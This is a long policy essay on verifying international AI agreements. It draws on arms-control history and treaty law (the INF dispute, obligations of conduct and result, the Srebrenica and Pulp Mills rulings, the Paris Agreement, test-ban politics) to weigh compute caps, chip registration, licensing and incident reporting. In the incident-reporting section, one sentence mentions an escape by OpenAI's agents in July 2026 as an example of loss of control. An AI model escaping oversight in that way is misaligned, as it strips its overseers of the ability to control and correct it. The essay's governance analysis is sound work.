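|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 1,600 |

A higher ceiling makes it harder to gain a decisive advantage by cheating. Under a complete ban, a few hidden missiles could give one side a monopoly. The INF Treaty avoided this danger because each superpower kept thousands of long-range warheads, so a few secret SS-20s would have changed very little. A ban that left neither side with other weapons of similar power would need much better detection.

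A number can also define the edge of a banned category. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that broke the ban, and later identified it as the 9M729. According to Baker, this is the only allegation of a secret, serious violation under the INF Treaty, START or New START.

In 2018, Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. He said Russia had then flown it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. If he was right, the two sets of tests together let Russia develop a banned missile, though each could look legal by itself.

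Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it displayed the missile's container and launcher. Everyone agreed that the missile existed, but the display could not establish how far it could fly. The United States left the treaty that August.

### Which AI rules would make a sighting count

For AI, a ban helps a verifier only if inspectors can recognise the banned thing when they find it. Four possible rules differ greatly in how easily inspectors could recognise what they prohibit.

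| Rule | Form | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of training runs | Ceiling | A complete record of one run, added up |
| Halt to all new frontier training | Ban with a numerical edge | Large-scale training at any site |
| No large clusters outside monitored sites | Ban with a numerical edge | The chips themselves |
| No superintelligence | Ban without an agreed edge | Possibly nothing until the system exists |

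A cap on training size has the same problem as the ceiling of 100 missiles. An inspector who sees a data centre training a model can't tell from that alone whether the cap has been broken, because training below the cap is legal. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP, and two sites each report a run of 6 × 10²⁴. Both runs are legal if they trained separate models, but if the second site continued training the first site's model, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the cap. The inspector has to trace the model from one site to the other, and the parties need rules for whether to count compute used for such things as generating synthetic data.

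Under a halt to all new frontier training, any large-scale training would be a breach, so inspectors would not have to pick out one illegal run among many legal ones. They may also be able to look for a physical difference between training and inference. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, explains that groups of chips training one model must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while groups that only answer users need to exchange very little. Limits on how states connect chips would therefore hamper an illegal run but barely affect inference.

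However, inference could hide training much as the SS-25 could hide the SS-20. In reasoning training, a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers. A ban on frontier training also needs a numerical threshold to define "frontier". If developers may still train small models or fine-tune old ones, inspectors again have to add up operations to check that those runs stay small. A halt to all training would avoid that counting, but it would also stop a hospital from adapting a model to its own records.

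A breach is easiest to recognise under the ban on large clusters outside monitored sites. An inspector who finds 1,000 specialised AI chips in an unregistered warehouse has proof of a breach without knowing what the chips computed. Registration works like the tag on a legal missile, since a missile found without a tag is a violation. Baker similarly argues that once states must declare their nuclear facilities, finding an undeclared one is strong evidence that something is wrong.

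This rule also has a numerical threshold, which is 16 H100 chips in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can measure a missile's range, but the parties would have to agree on how many chips of another type equal one H100. The treaty would also have to specify when chips in separate buildings form one cluster.

Finding small clusters is much harder than recognising them. Scher compares one H100's power use to an average home's, so an illegal cluster of 20 would use about as much electricity as a small apartment building.

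Schelling's warning about low ceilings also applies to hidden chips, because a small hidden cluster gives a larger advantage under a stricter agreement. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 1,000 hidden chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. That is about 1 per cent of the largest legal training run if the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, but 13 times the largest legal run if the limit is 10²⁴.

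A ban on superintelligence is the most absolute of the four rules, but also the hardest to apply to what an inspector might see. Proof that a finished system met the definition would come too late. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, because nobody knows how much more progress would produce superintelligence. Scharre and Lamberth doubt that "no AI" could ever be as clear as "no gas", since people disagree about what counts as AI. People also disagree about what counts as superintelligence.

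Scharre and Lamberth suggest one way to ban a technology before it exists: focus on what its makers intend instead of on technical details. The ban on blinding lasers, for example, covers lasers designed to blind people permanently. A ban on trying to build superintelligence could work the same way, and an internal plan or an engineer's testimony could prove a breach. But somebody inside the project would have to provide that evidence. To give outsiders something they could find themselves, the parties would need to add a rule about physical objects, and unregistered chips are the best candidate.

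## Whether a treaty should require efforts or outcomes

Treaties bind states, but private companies do most frontier AI training. Unregistered chips in a warehouse may therefore prove that somebody broke a rule without proving that the government did. If a company trains a forbidden model despite its government's honest efforts to stop it, the government has broken a treaty that requires it to prevent such training, but not one that only requires it to try.

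International lawyers distinguish obligations of result from obligations of conduct. Under an obligation of result, a state must bring about or prevent a stated outcome, and good intentions do not excuse failure. Under an obligation of conduct, it must make a required effort, and it complies even if the effort fails. For example, a competent surgeon whose patient dies may have done everything required, whereas a courier who loses a parcel has not. The usual standard of effort is due diligence, which is roughly the care one can reasonably expect of a state given what it knew and what it could do.

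Older documents use "obligation of conduct" and "obligation of result" differently. Roberto Ago's *Sixth report on State responsibility* (1977), written for the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, separated duties to take "a specific course of conduct" from duties to achieve "a particular result" by whatever means the state chose. Under Ago's definitions, a duty to pass a particular law is an obligation of conduct, but most lawyers today would call it an obligation of result, because the state has either passed the law or not. Dupuy (1999) criticised Ago's terminology as misleading, and the Commission left the distinction out of its final articles in 2001. AI negotiators who copy definitions from the 1977 drafts could require a specific act when they meant to require an effort.

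### What a duty to prevent requires

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. Serbia had given those forces political, military and financial support. The International Court of Justice (2007) did not hold Serbia responsible for committing the genocide. It did not find Serbia complicit either, which would have required proof that Serbia's leaders knew what the killers intended. But it ruled that Serbia had broken its promise under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide.

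The Court treated that promise as an obligation of conduct, meaning that a state must use "all means reasonably available" but does not have to succeed. What a state must do depends largely on its influence over the people involved, and Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other state had. The duty applied once Serbia's leaders had reason to see a serious danger of genocide, even if they were not certain it was coming. Serbia could not excuse itself by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because the combined efforts of several states might have worked.

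Serbia had a duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, which is in Bosnia, so a duty based on influence can apply beyond a state's borders. A similar duty for AI might require a government to act on data centres that its companies run abroad, which a ban limited to its own territory would not cover.

However, the Court held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide happens. If judges read an AI treaty the same way, a government could neglect its duty to prevent a dangerous AI system for years and breach the treaty only if somebody built one. The Court said it was not deciding what "prevent" means in other treaties. The drafters of an AI agreement could therefore avoid this problem by stating that neglect is a breach in itself.

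Judge Leonid Skotnikov objected that the duty as the Court described it was "hardly measurable at all in legal terms", according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007). He would have made it an obligation of result that applied only in territory a state controls. That rule is easier to apply, but it would probably have cleared Serbia.

### A breach that needed only dates

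In 2005 Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required each country to protect the river, and to notify and consult the other before approving such a project. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice ruled that Uruguay had breached its duties to notify and consult Argentina, but not its duty to protect the river.

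Uruguay had to notify and consult Argentina before it authorised the mills, and it had not done so (Payne, 2010). The International Court of Justice could establish that largely from the order of events. To decide whether Uruguay had taken enough care of the river, the Court had to weigh evidence about the mill's discharges and the water. It found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had lacked due diligence or that the mill had harmed the river.

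The Court considered its finding against Uruguay a sufficient remedy for the breach that was easier to prove, and the mill kept operating.

### How the Paris Agreement combines the two

Article 4 of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change contains both kinds of obligation. Each government must prepare a national plan for cutting emissions and submit a new one every five years, which the International Court of Justice classed as obligations of result in an advisory opinion of July 2025. Each government must also "pursue domestic mitigation measures" to carry out its plan, which the Court classed as an obligation of conduct. A government therefore breaches the article if it submits no plan, but not if it does its best and still misses its own target.

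The opinion gives governments less freedom to submit empty plans than some had argued for. A plan must reflect a country's "highest possible ambition", and the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Passing a law "as a mere formality" is not enough, and governments must also supervise private companies. But the required effort varies with a country's wealth, circumstances and past emissions, so governments can still dispute whether a particular plan is good enough.

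The earlier Kyoto Protocol required results. It bound 37 industrialised countries and the European Union to cut emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. A second round of targets covered 2013 to 2020 but came into force only on 31 December 2020, the day it ended. Governments were readier to promise efforts than results, and the Paris Agreement placed obligations on all its parties, rich and poor. In 2023, however, the parties acknowledged that their efforts had not put them on track to meet its goals.

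### One aim in four drafts

Suppose several governments want to prevent anyone from creating a superintelligence. They could write that aim into a treaty in at least four ways. The table uses the size limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

| Wording | What breaches it | Evidence needed | When a breach becomes visible | Who bears the risk of an honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence shall be created in a party's territory | The system exists there, whoever built it | Proof of what the system can do | After someone has built it | The host state in law, everyone in practice |
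| No training run shall exceed 10²⁴ FLOP | Any larger run | Chip counts and records of the run | During the run, with good monitoring | The host state |
| Each party shall prohibit and prevent such runs by private actors | No law, or weak enforcement | The law and enforcement records | At once if there is no law, but perhaps only after a forbidden run if enforcement is weak | The other states, if "prevent" means making an effort |
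| Each party shall use due diligence to prevent dangerous systems | Less care than the risk required | What the government knew, could have done and did | When others review its records, or only after a dangerous system exists | The other states |

The ban on superintelligence matches the treaty's aim exactly, but the threat of legal responsibility would give governments little extra reason to comply. Governments that fear superintelligence already have a stronger reason to prevent it than any sanction could provide, and those that don't may expect the system to make them too powerful to punish.

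Monitors can detect a breach of the size limit before anyone has a dangerous model, but they would have to work fast. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 10,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so an annual declaration would be useless as a warning.

The size limit also makes honest governments responsible for what companies do. Suppose ten states enforce the limit well, but each still has a 2 per cent chance a year that a company evades it. The chance that at least one state breaches the treaty within ten years is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If any breach let the other states withdraw, the agreement would probably not last. The parties could give a government a short period to stop an illegal run, delete the model and report what happened before treating the run as a serious breach.

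In the duty to "prohibit and prevent" large training runs, "prohibit" is an obligation of result, because a state either has a law against them or doesn't. "Prevent" is unclear. It could require a proper effort, as it does in the Genocide Convention, or it could require stopping every run, which is how Skotnikov would read it within a state's own territory. The Scher draft also prohibits large runs and aims to prevent them, so its drafters would have to settle this too.

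This wording also mentions only private actors, so read literally, it would not limit what a government's own laboratory could train. The Court inferred from the duty to prevent genocide that states must not commit it themselves, but several judges rejected that inference. A treaty should state explicitly that its limits apply to governments, because rivals fear secret state programmes most.

### How much care counts as due diligence

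According to the legal website Just Security, international law arguably already requires governments to try to prevent harm abroad from AI agents developed or deployed in their territory. But lawyers disagree about whether this kind of care, known as due diligence, is a duty in its own right or only a way of measuring compliance with other duties. The International Law Commission took up the topic in 2025, and UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) reports that the Commission's first study acknowledges this lack of clarity. Governments that want such a duty for AI would do better to write it into a treaty than to wait for lawyers to agree.

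The duty usually depends on what a state knew. In a 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not "knowingly" let others use its territory to harm another state. It added that finding something harmful in a state's territory does not prove the government knew about it. A similar, voluntary UN norm on cyberattacks does not require governments to monitor all computer activity in their territory. Under such a rule, a government that never asked what its data centres were training could claim it did not know.

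The 2025 climate opinion set a stricter standard. States must look for information about a risk, assess it, and act on plausible warnings before the science is certain. They must take more care when the possible harm is more serious, and richer states must do more than poorer ones. Judges who applied this reasoning to AI would expect a great deal of the United States and China.

But the Court called the climate standard "stringent" partly because scientists had established the danger beyond dispute. AI researchers have no comparable consensus. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction at about 10 per cent, while others disagree. A government accused of doing too little could argue that a contested risk requires less care. To prevent this argument, the treaty could list the minimum steps that due diligence requires.

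Existing standards could help fill in that list. In 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, released guidance on AI due diligence, which AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* describes. The guidance is for companies rather than states, but the Court accepts that non-binding standards can help show what due diligence requires. Reviewers could therefore ask whether a government had held its AI companies to them.

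### Effort on paper and effort in practice

Duties of effort have the advantage of leaving records. A government that enforces a limit on training runs will have inspection reports, a budget, refused applications and perhaps prosecutions. Other states can review all this before anything goes wrong and without seeing how any company trains its models.

A government can also produce much of this paperwork without enforcing anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival's enforcement is a sham. Governments that really enforce the limit pass a review of their records 95 per cent of the time, and those whose enforcement is a sham pass 70 per cent of the time. If the rival passes, the chance that its enforcement is a sham falls only to 24 per cent.

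Reviewers would learn more by testing enforcement directly, for example by posing as customers and trying to rent enough computing power for an illegal run. If sincere governments catch 80 per cent of these attempts and insincere ones catch 10 per cent, a rival that catches one has only about a 5 per cent chance of being insincere. Sincere governments would still miss one attempt in five, so a single failure shouldn't count as a breach.

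Somebody also has to judge the results, and a court would be too slow. Bosnia filed its case at the International Court of Justice in 1993, and the judgment came 14 years later. The Court also cannot hear a case against a state without that state's consent, and neither the United States nor China has given general consent. An AI agreement that relied on due diligence would need its own reviewers who could reach a finding within weeks.

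### Who pays when honest efforts fail

Under a duty of effort, other states bear the loss if a government takes care but fails to prevent harm. A treaty could instead require the government to compensate them even though it has broken no rule. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a similar rule in a model domestic law, which would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm they cause, however careful they were. The institute argues that the most powerful AI companies cannot be trusted to take reasonable care.

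Such rules are much less developed between states. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that legal scholars have given too little attention to compensation and responsibility for AI harm that crosses borders. The climate opinion also declined to apply the polluter-pays principle directly between states unless a treaty provides for it, so AI negotiators would have to write the rule into their treaty. Compensation could work after a cyberattack that shuts down a neighbouring country's hospitals, but not after a disaster that leaves nobody able to pay or collect it.

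### Licences, reports and incident notices

Governments could make a broad duty easier to check by attaching required procedures to it. ICT4Peace (2026) proposes binding international rules only for extreme risks, such as loss of control over frontier systems, and only above a threshold of compute and capability. It models this on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. A treaty with this scope could require each government to license every large training run, report its licences to the other parties and notify them of serious incidents.

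Each of these procedures is an obligation of result, like the duty to submit a climate plan. They also produce checkable claims of the kind Shih and colleagues discuss, such as "every run above 10²² FLOP had a licence before it began", rather than uncheckable ones such as "this government is preventing dangerous AI". An unlicensed run would be a breach from its first day, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

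Procedures can also make it harder for a government to plead ignorance. Once a company has applied for a licence, its government knows about the run and has to decide whether it is safe. McIntyre, in *The World Court’s Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, notes that the Pulp Mills judgment linked notifying other states of new projects to meeting the duty of due diligence. A government that failed to notify its neighbours of a large run could therefore breach its duty of due diligence as well as its duty to notify.

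GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting incidents. Its list of reportable incidents includes the theft of a model's parameters, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and a significant loss of control. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would probably have qualified. A treaty should not treat the incident itself as a breach, because governments would then have a reason to hide it. Even so, the other parties could not tell from a state's silence whether it had no incidents or had concealed them.

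Procedural requirements also don't limit what a government may finally decide. Uruguay could have notified and consulted Argentina and then perhaps built the same mill, and a government could license every training run that a company proposed. A licensing rule therefore needs a limit on what governments may license, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling. The treaty could require governments to enforce that limit against companies with due diligence, and count weak enforcement as a breach even if no forbidden run has taken place. An honest government deceived by a company would then remain in compliance, provided it stopped and reported the run when it discovered it. A government running its own secret project would break almost all of these rules, but the project would not appear in its licensing records, so its rivals would still have to find the chips.

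## When the verification objection is used to block agreements

A government that rejects an agreement on the grounds that rivals could hide a breach may be reporting a technical finding, judging that the risk left after verification is too high, or giving a respectable reason for refusing something it never wanted. Outsiders need to know which of these it is doing, because better sensors might satisfy an official who worries about hidden nuclear tests, but not one who wants to keep testing.

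In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) found that governments in the test ban talks agreed on verification when the key players at home and abroad wanted a treaty and thought they could accept the burdens of monitoring. Players who didn't want a treaty made the real difficulties of verification worse to block it. According to Daley's summary of Gallagher's later work, technical evidence limits what anyone can plausibly claim, because instruments have known detection limits and false alarm rates, and politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

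AMC Insights (2026) scored how intensively treaties verify compliance and gave START about 59 and the Biological Weapons Convention about 19. It concluded that political conditions explained the unusual scores better than the danger of the weapons did. A technical explanation is still possible, since biological weapons are harder to inspect than missiles.

### From "adequate" to "effective"

Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, American officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they could detect any cheating that threatened the military balance in time to respond. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, argued that a violation small enough to hide would not be worth the political risk, and that one large enough to affect the military balance would be detectable.

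The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, which Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes as a more stringent test that emphasised on-site inspection. But the administration never made its new standard entirely clear, according to *The politics of verification*, a 1980s study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Christopher Ford, a former State Department verification official, writes in New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* that American officials have traditionally used the "Baker-Nitze test", which requires them to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. "Adequate" had meant almost the same thing in the 1970s, so the adjective alone is little guide to how much an official is demanding.

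SIPRI distinguishes three schools of thought that differ much more.

| School | Violations that matter | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | Those that affect the military balance | Detection in time to respond |
| Legalistic | All of them, since small breaches show bad faith | Close monitoring of every provision |
| Metaphysical | Those that nobody has found | Nothing |

President Reagan took a legalistic position in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which requires "strict compliance with all provisions" of arms control agreements. The metaphysical school's motto was that the United States had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden. The same is true of any country, whether or not it is hiding something. In the late 1950s, John Kennedy and General Maxwell Taylor even took the lack of evidence of large-scale Soviet missile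 deployment as a sign that it was about to begin.

Good data may not settle such an argument. SIPRI describes a plan in which a state moves a limited number of missile launchers among many shelters and opens a random sample of the shelters for satellites to photograph. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the treaty allows 100 launchers in 1,000 shelters, and the state opens 50. If it is complying, the satellites should photograph about five launchers. If it secretly has 140, they should photograph about seven. Suppose they photograph six. The probability of that result is about 16 per cent in either case, so analysts who disagreed about whether the state was complying can go on disagreeing.

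### Inspection as espionage, and demands made to be refused

In June 1946 the American diplomat Bernard Baruch proposed international control of atomic energy. The United States would give up its nuclear weapons in stages as the control system began to work. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and then working out how to check the ban. Each sequence favoured the country that proposed it, since only the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union had more to hide from inspectors.

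Soviet officials later treated inspection without disarmament as spying. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military bases and allow each other's reconnaissance aircraft to fly over their territory. SIPRI reports that the United States already had enough weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate information about where those forces were. The flights would have supplied that information, so the Soviet Union had a sound military reason to refuse, as it did. Many people believe Eisenhower's government expected the refusal.

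The espionage argument could also excuse refusing any useful check. In 1961 the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Valerian Zorin, said his country favoured strict control over disarmament but opposed control over armaments. On that principle, inspectors could watch soldiers destroy 100 missiles but could not count the ones that remained, so they could never verify a limit on the total.

American presidents made demands they could expect Moscow to refuse. In the talks that led to the 1972 missile agreements, Nixon told his delegation to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. His chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, later wrote that Nixon "must have known" this condition had little or no chance of being accepted. Both countries then deployed thousands of these warheads.

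### Suspicions that proved right, and one that did not

Sceptics have sometimes been right about cheating. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it. The sceptics were right about Soviet honesty, but the case also counts against the claim that nobody could verify the treaty, because satellites found the radar before it was working.

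North Korea's breach occurred where inspectors could not look. A 1994 agreement froze the country's plutonium programme under inspection, but in the years that followed, inspectors were not allowed to search for undeclared activities. In October 2002 North Korea told American officials that it was trying to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb, according to VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002* (2002). The Soviet biological weapons programme likewise grew under a treaty with no inspectors.

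Iraq shows how the same suspicion can be mistaken. The country had hidden weapons from inspectors in the 1990s, and in 2002 American officials belittled a new UN inspection team before it arrived. VERTIC, a London group that studies verification, warned at the time that inspectors could never convince complete sceptics that nothing was left to find. After the 2003 invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

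### Three tests of sincerity

Sceptics are sometimes right, so it is better to test an objection than to dismiss it. One test is whether the objector names a standard that would be good enough, because others can then examine the reasoning behind it. In the earlier two-state example, a 50 per cent chance of detection was enough when undetected cheating was worth 5, mutual restraint 3 and detected cheating 1. An official who demands 90 per cent is implying that undetected cheating is worth 21, or seven times as much as restraint (0.1 × 21 + 0.9 × 1 = 3). That might be true of a technology that could give one state permanent dominance, but the official should have to argue for it.

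Another test is whether the objector accepts access when the other side offers it, and would grant the same access in return. The United States could demand inspections at little risk to its own secrets as long as Moscow refused them. When Gorbachev became willing to allow intrusive inspections in 1987, Washington found that it did not want inspectors arriving at any time and place either. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, had doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like to see "Soviet colonels" walking through its secret workshops.

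Another useful question is whether the objector applies the same standard to agreements it favours. Some differences are reasonable. The US arms control agency said that adequate verification depended on how hostile the parties were, how dangerous a violation would be, how easily the victim could respond and how politically valuable the treaty was. A government may therefore demand stricter verification for one treaty than for another, but it should be able to explain the difference in terms of these factors.

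An honest expert who concludes that no monitoring would work will fail to name a sufficient standard, just as a cynic will. So the tests are more informative when used together.

### The Senate and the test ban

The debate over muffled nuclear tests was partly technical and partly tactical. Daley points out that testing in a cavity was a real way to cheat, but how hard it would be depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban could choose the assumptions that made cheating easiest and treat any remaining chance of it as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters could stress the difficulty of building the cavity and the consequences of being caught.

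By October 1999, when the Senate voted on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, officials conceded that very small tests might escape detection. Defence Secretary William Cohen and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that such tests would not matter militarily. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, objected that the ban was permanent and that without testing the United States would lose confidence in its own weapons, and better seismometers could not have answered either objection.

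The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, with only four Republicans in favour. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, said afterwards that thoughtful senators had found it "not verifiable" and fundamentally flawed. Lott had scheduled the vote only 12 days in advance, after the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee had refused for two years to consider the treaty. In *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*, Kimball (1999) blames the defeat on partisanship and dislike of President Clinton, but Kimball had campaigned for the treaty.

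Arlen Specter, one of the four Republicans, said on the Senate floor that senators had attended a five-hour secret briefing. He said John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee and voted against the treaty, had told him that the evidence was adequate to support a vote either way. Specter concluded that ratification was "essentially a political question" (Congressional Record, 1999).

International Information Programs' *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999) reported that many senators who voted against the treaty still wanted the United States to continue its own moratorium on testing. The country therefore kept the restraint but gave up the right to request inspections elsewhere. Opponents could reply that a president can end a moratorium at any time. That is a fair argument against a permanent ban, but it has little to do with detecting foreign tests. Doubts about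 verification were real in 1999, but they were probably not decisive for senators who thought the country might need to test again. The Reagan administration had been more candid when it said, as Gallagher notes, that a complete ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified.

### Germs in 2001 and warheads in 2002

By July 2001, negotiators had spent six and a half years on a protocol that would add declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that delegates speaking for more than 50 of about 55 participating states supported using the chairman's text as the basis for a final agreement. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, then rejected the text and said no modification could make it achieve its objectives.

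In USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley argued that factories making the ingredients of chemical weapons are limited in number and easy to recognise, while the United States alone had thousands and perhaps tens of thousands of relevant biological facilities. States would declare only some of these, and inspectors would regularly visit only some of those declared. Suppose a country has 10,000 such facilities, declares 500 and receives 50 visits a year. A typical facility has a 1 in 200 chance of a visit that year, and a secret laboratory has no chance of one. Mahley added that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give reliable results, and that visits could expose commercial secrets and American biodefence research.

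The argument about routine visits is strong, though the protocol also provided for investigations of suspected violations. Mahley had discussed the talks with a House subcommittee two weeks earlier (*The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). The question there was again how much an imperfect check was worth. James Leonard, another witness at the hearing, accepted that the protocol was imperfect but thought it would still improve American security.

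Later American conduct casts doubt on whether verification was the whole objection. In November 2001 the United States proposed international investigations of suspicious outbreaks. The state under investigation would have had to admit investigators to the outbreak site but would have kept control of the area, and the proposal did not cover suspicious facilities. In December, less than two hours before a review conference was due to end, the United States demanded that the negotiating group's mandate be terminated. VERTIC observes that Washington rejected strong verification because it would expose secrets and weak verification because it would give false confidence, which left no acceptable version. VERTIC also thought that other governments, including China, Iran and Russia, were hiding behind the American position.

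Ten months after rejecting the protocol, the same administration signed the Moscow Treaty with Russia. Each country promised to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed long-range nuclear warheads by 31 December 2012. The treaty had no verification provisions of its own and did not limit warheads in storage, where the United States planned to keep about 2,400 ready for use. Inspections under START could help verify the limit, but they were due to end in December 2009, three years before it applied.

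In an essay in VERTIC's yearbook, Gallagher compares the two decisions. The administration said detailed verification of the Moscow Treaty would only institutionalise mistrust, but it rejected the biological protocol partly because its checks could not reliably detect cheating. The difference is partly defensible, because relations with Russia were good, both countries wanted to cut their arsenals anyway, and a few hundred extra warheads would not have changed much. But those reasons show that the administration could accept weak verification when it liked the rest of the agreement.

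### Fissile material and weapons in space

In July 2004 the Bush administration said it still wanted a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, but that nobody could verify one effectively. It argued that sufficiently thorough inspections would cost too much and endanger military secrets. Verification would indeed have been difficult, because a nuclear-armed state could hide new material among its existing stocks, and inspectors might learn about the fuel in its submarines. But international inspectors had monitored civilian enrichment and reprocessing plants in other countries for decades.

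In 2006 the United States proposed a treaty without international inspections, so it was using the verification objection to oppose inspections, not the ban itself. President Obama resumed seeking a verifiable treaty in 2009. Monitoring technology had not changed much over the previous five years, which suggests that he and his predecessor differed mainly over how much uncertainty and intrusion to accept.

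Disputes over space weapons are similarly mixed. The Reagan administration said a ban on anti-satellite weapons would be unverifiable. SIPRI cites an analysis that found many of the officials concerned opposed a ban in principle. It also cites other analysts who thought one would be highly verifiable. When Russia and China proposed a treaty against weapons in space in 2008, the United States objected that the treaty had no means of verification and didn't cover anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground. The second objection was about a real gap, since China had destroyed a satellite with such a missile the year before.

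Governments can avoid part of this dispute by restricting activities that everyone can see, but such a rule can still fail because a government dislikes what it prohibits. For example, a missile that destroys a satellite leaves debris that radars can track. The United States promised in 2022 not to destroy satellites in missile tests, but Russia and China voted against a UN resolution urging other states to do the same.

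### "China would not honour a pause"

Officials often combine the claim that China would ignore an AI pause with the claim that nobody could verify one. The first is a prediction about what China's government wants and the second is about what others could detect, so they need different answers. Better monitoring could change China's behaviour if it would cheat only when it expected to escape notice. Monitoring would not help if China would cheat openly, because the problem would then be enforcement.

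Vice President Vance was unsure in 2025 whether the United States would pause AI, partly because China might not pause. His worry is reasonable, and his uncertainty is poor evidence of a pretext, but he did not say what monitoring would resolve it. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, who quote him, propose chips with a secure processor that could block a forbidden computation, such as part of an oversized training run. Several parties would have to approve any change to the rules for what the chips block. Nobody has built this system at scale, so it does not yet resolve Vance's worry, but support for developing it would be a sign that the concern is sincere.

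Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, passes more of the tests. He made verification his condition for a pause, and he also signed the July 2026 letter asking for the tools to verify one. He could go further by saying how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, and how quickly. Scher and colleagues show that this is possible in their draft agreement, which gives numbers for both chips and training runs. Companies that demand verification of China would also have to accept it themselves, and Anthropic's redactions from METR's study of the company's progress suggest that this could be hard.

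Trump's position in November 2026 is different, because he rejected global regulation of AI altogether. Verification would not satisfy someone who objects to the rules themselves. Yet his administration announced an understanding with China on human involvement in military decisions, which has no verification. As with the Moscow Treaty, these positions can be consistent if keeping the promise requires giving up little and a breach would do limited damage. But his government can't claim to reject every AI commitment it can't check.

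The same tests apply to China. Like Gromyko's 1946 proposal, Xi's call in Shenzhen to keep AI under human control offers a principle but no way to verify compliance. China could show that it intends more than that by naming the data centres it would open to inspection and the records it would share if the United States did the same.

### How doubt and secrecy feed each other

Even sincere objectors could make an agreement harder to reach. Daley imagines a treaty that requires the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let monitors follow them. It would give both countries some warning without limiting what either builds. Fear of spying limits what monitors may see. Politicians, security agencies and others who must consent to the treaty can then use the remaining doubts to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring,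 which raises the fear of spying again.

Better technology can speed up or slow down this cycle. An AI system that is better at spotting an illegal training run in a rival's records may also extract more secrets from those records. States also have to consider what future systems could infer from records they hand over today. Daley expects some technical objections to expose real defects and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

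To tell them apart, Daley would have the parties agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test for, disclose who paid for each test, have independent teams repeat it, and publish the range of uncertainty. A panel that both sides trust could handle methods too sensitive to publish. Anyone who wanted more access would then have to point to a tested weakness instead of an imagined one. Daley expects this to slow the cycle but not end it, because the two governments might not trust the panel and would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

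Reciprocity could also slow the growth of demands for access to AI data centres, as it tempered American demands for missile inspections. If the United States had to open one of its own data centres each time it asked to enter a Chinese one, American officials would have a reason to ask only for the access they need. But this restrains only governments that want an agreement, since one that wants the talks to fail can keep asking for access it knows neither side will grant.
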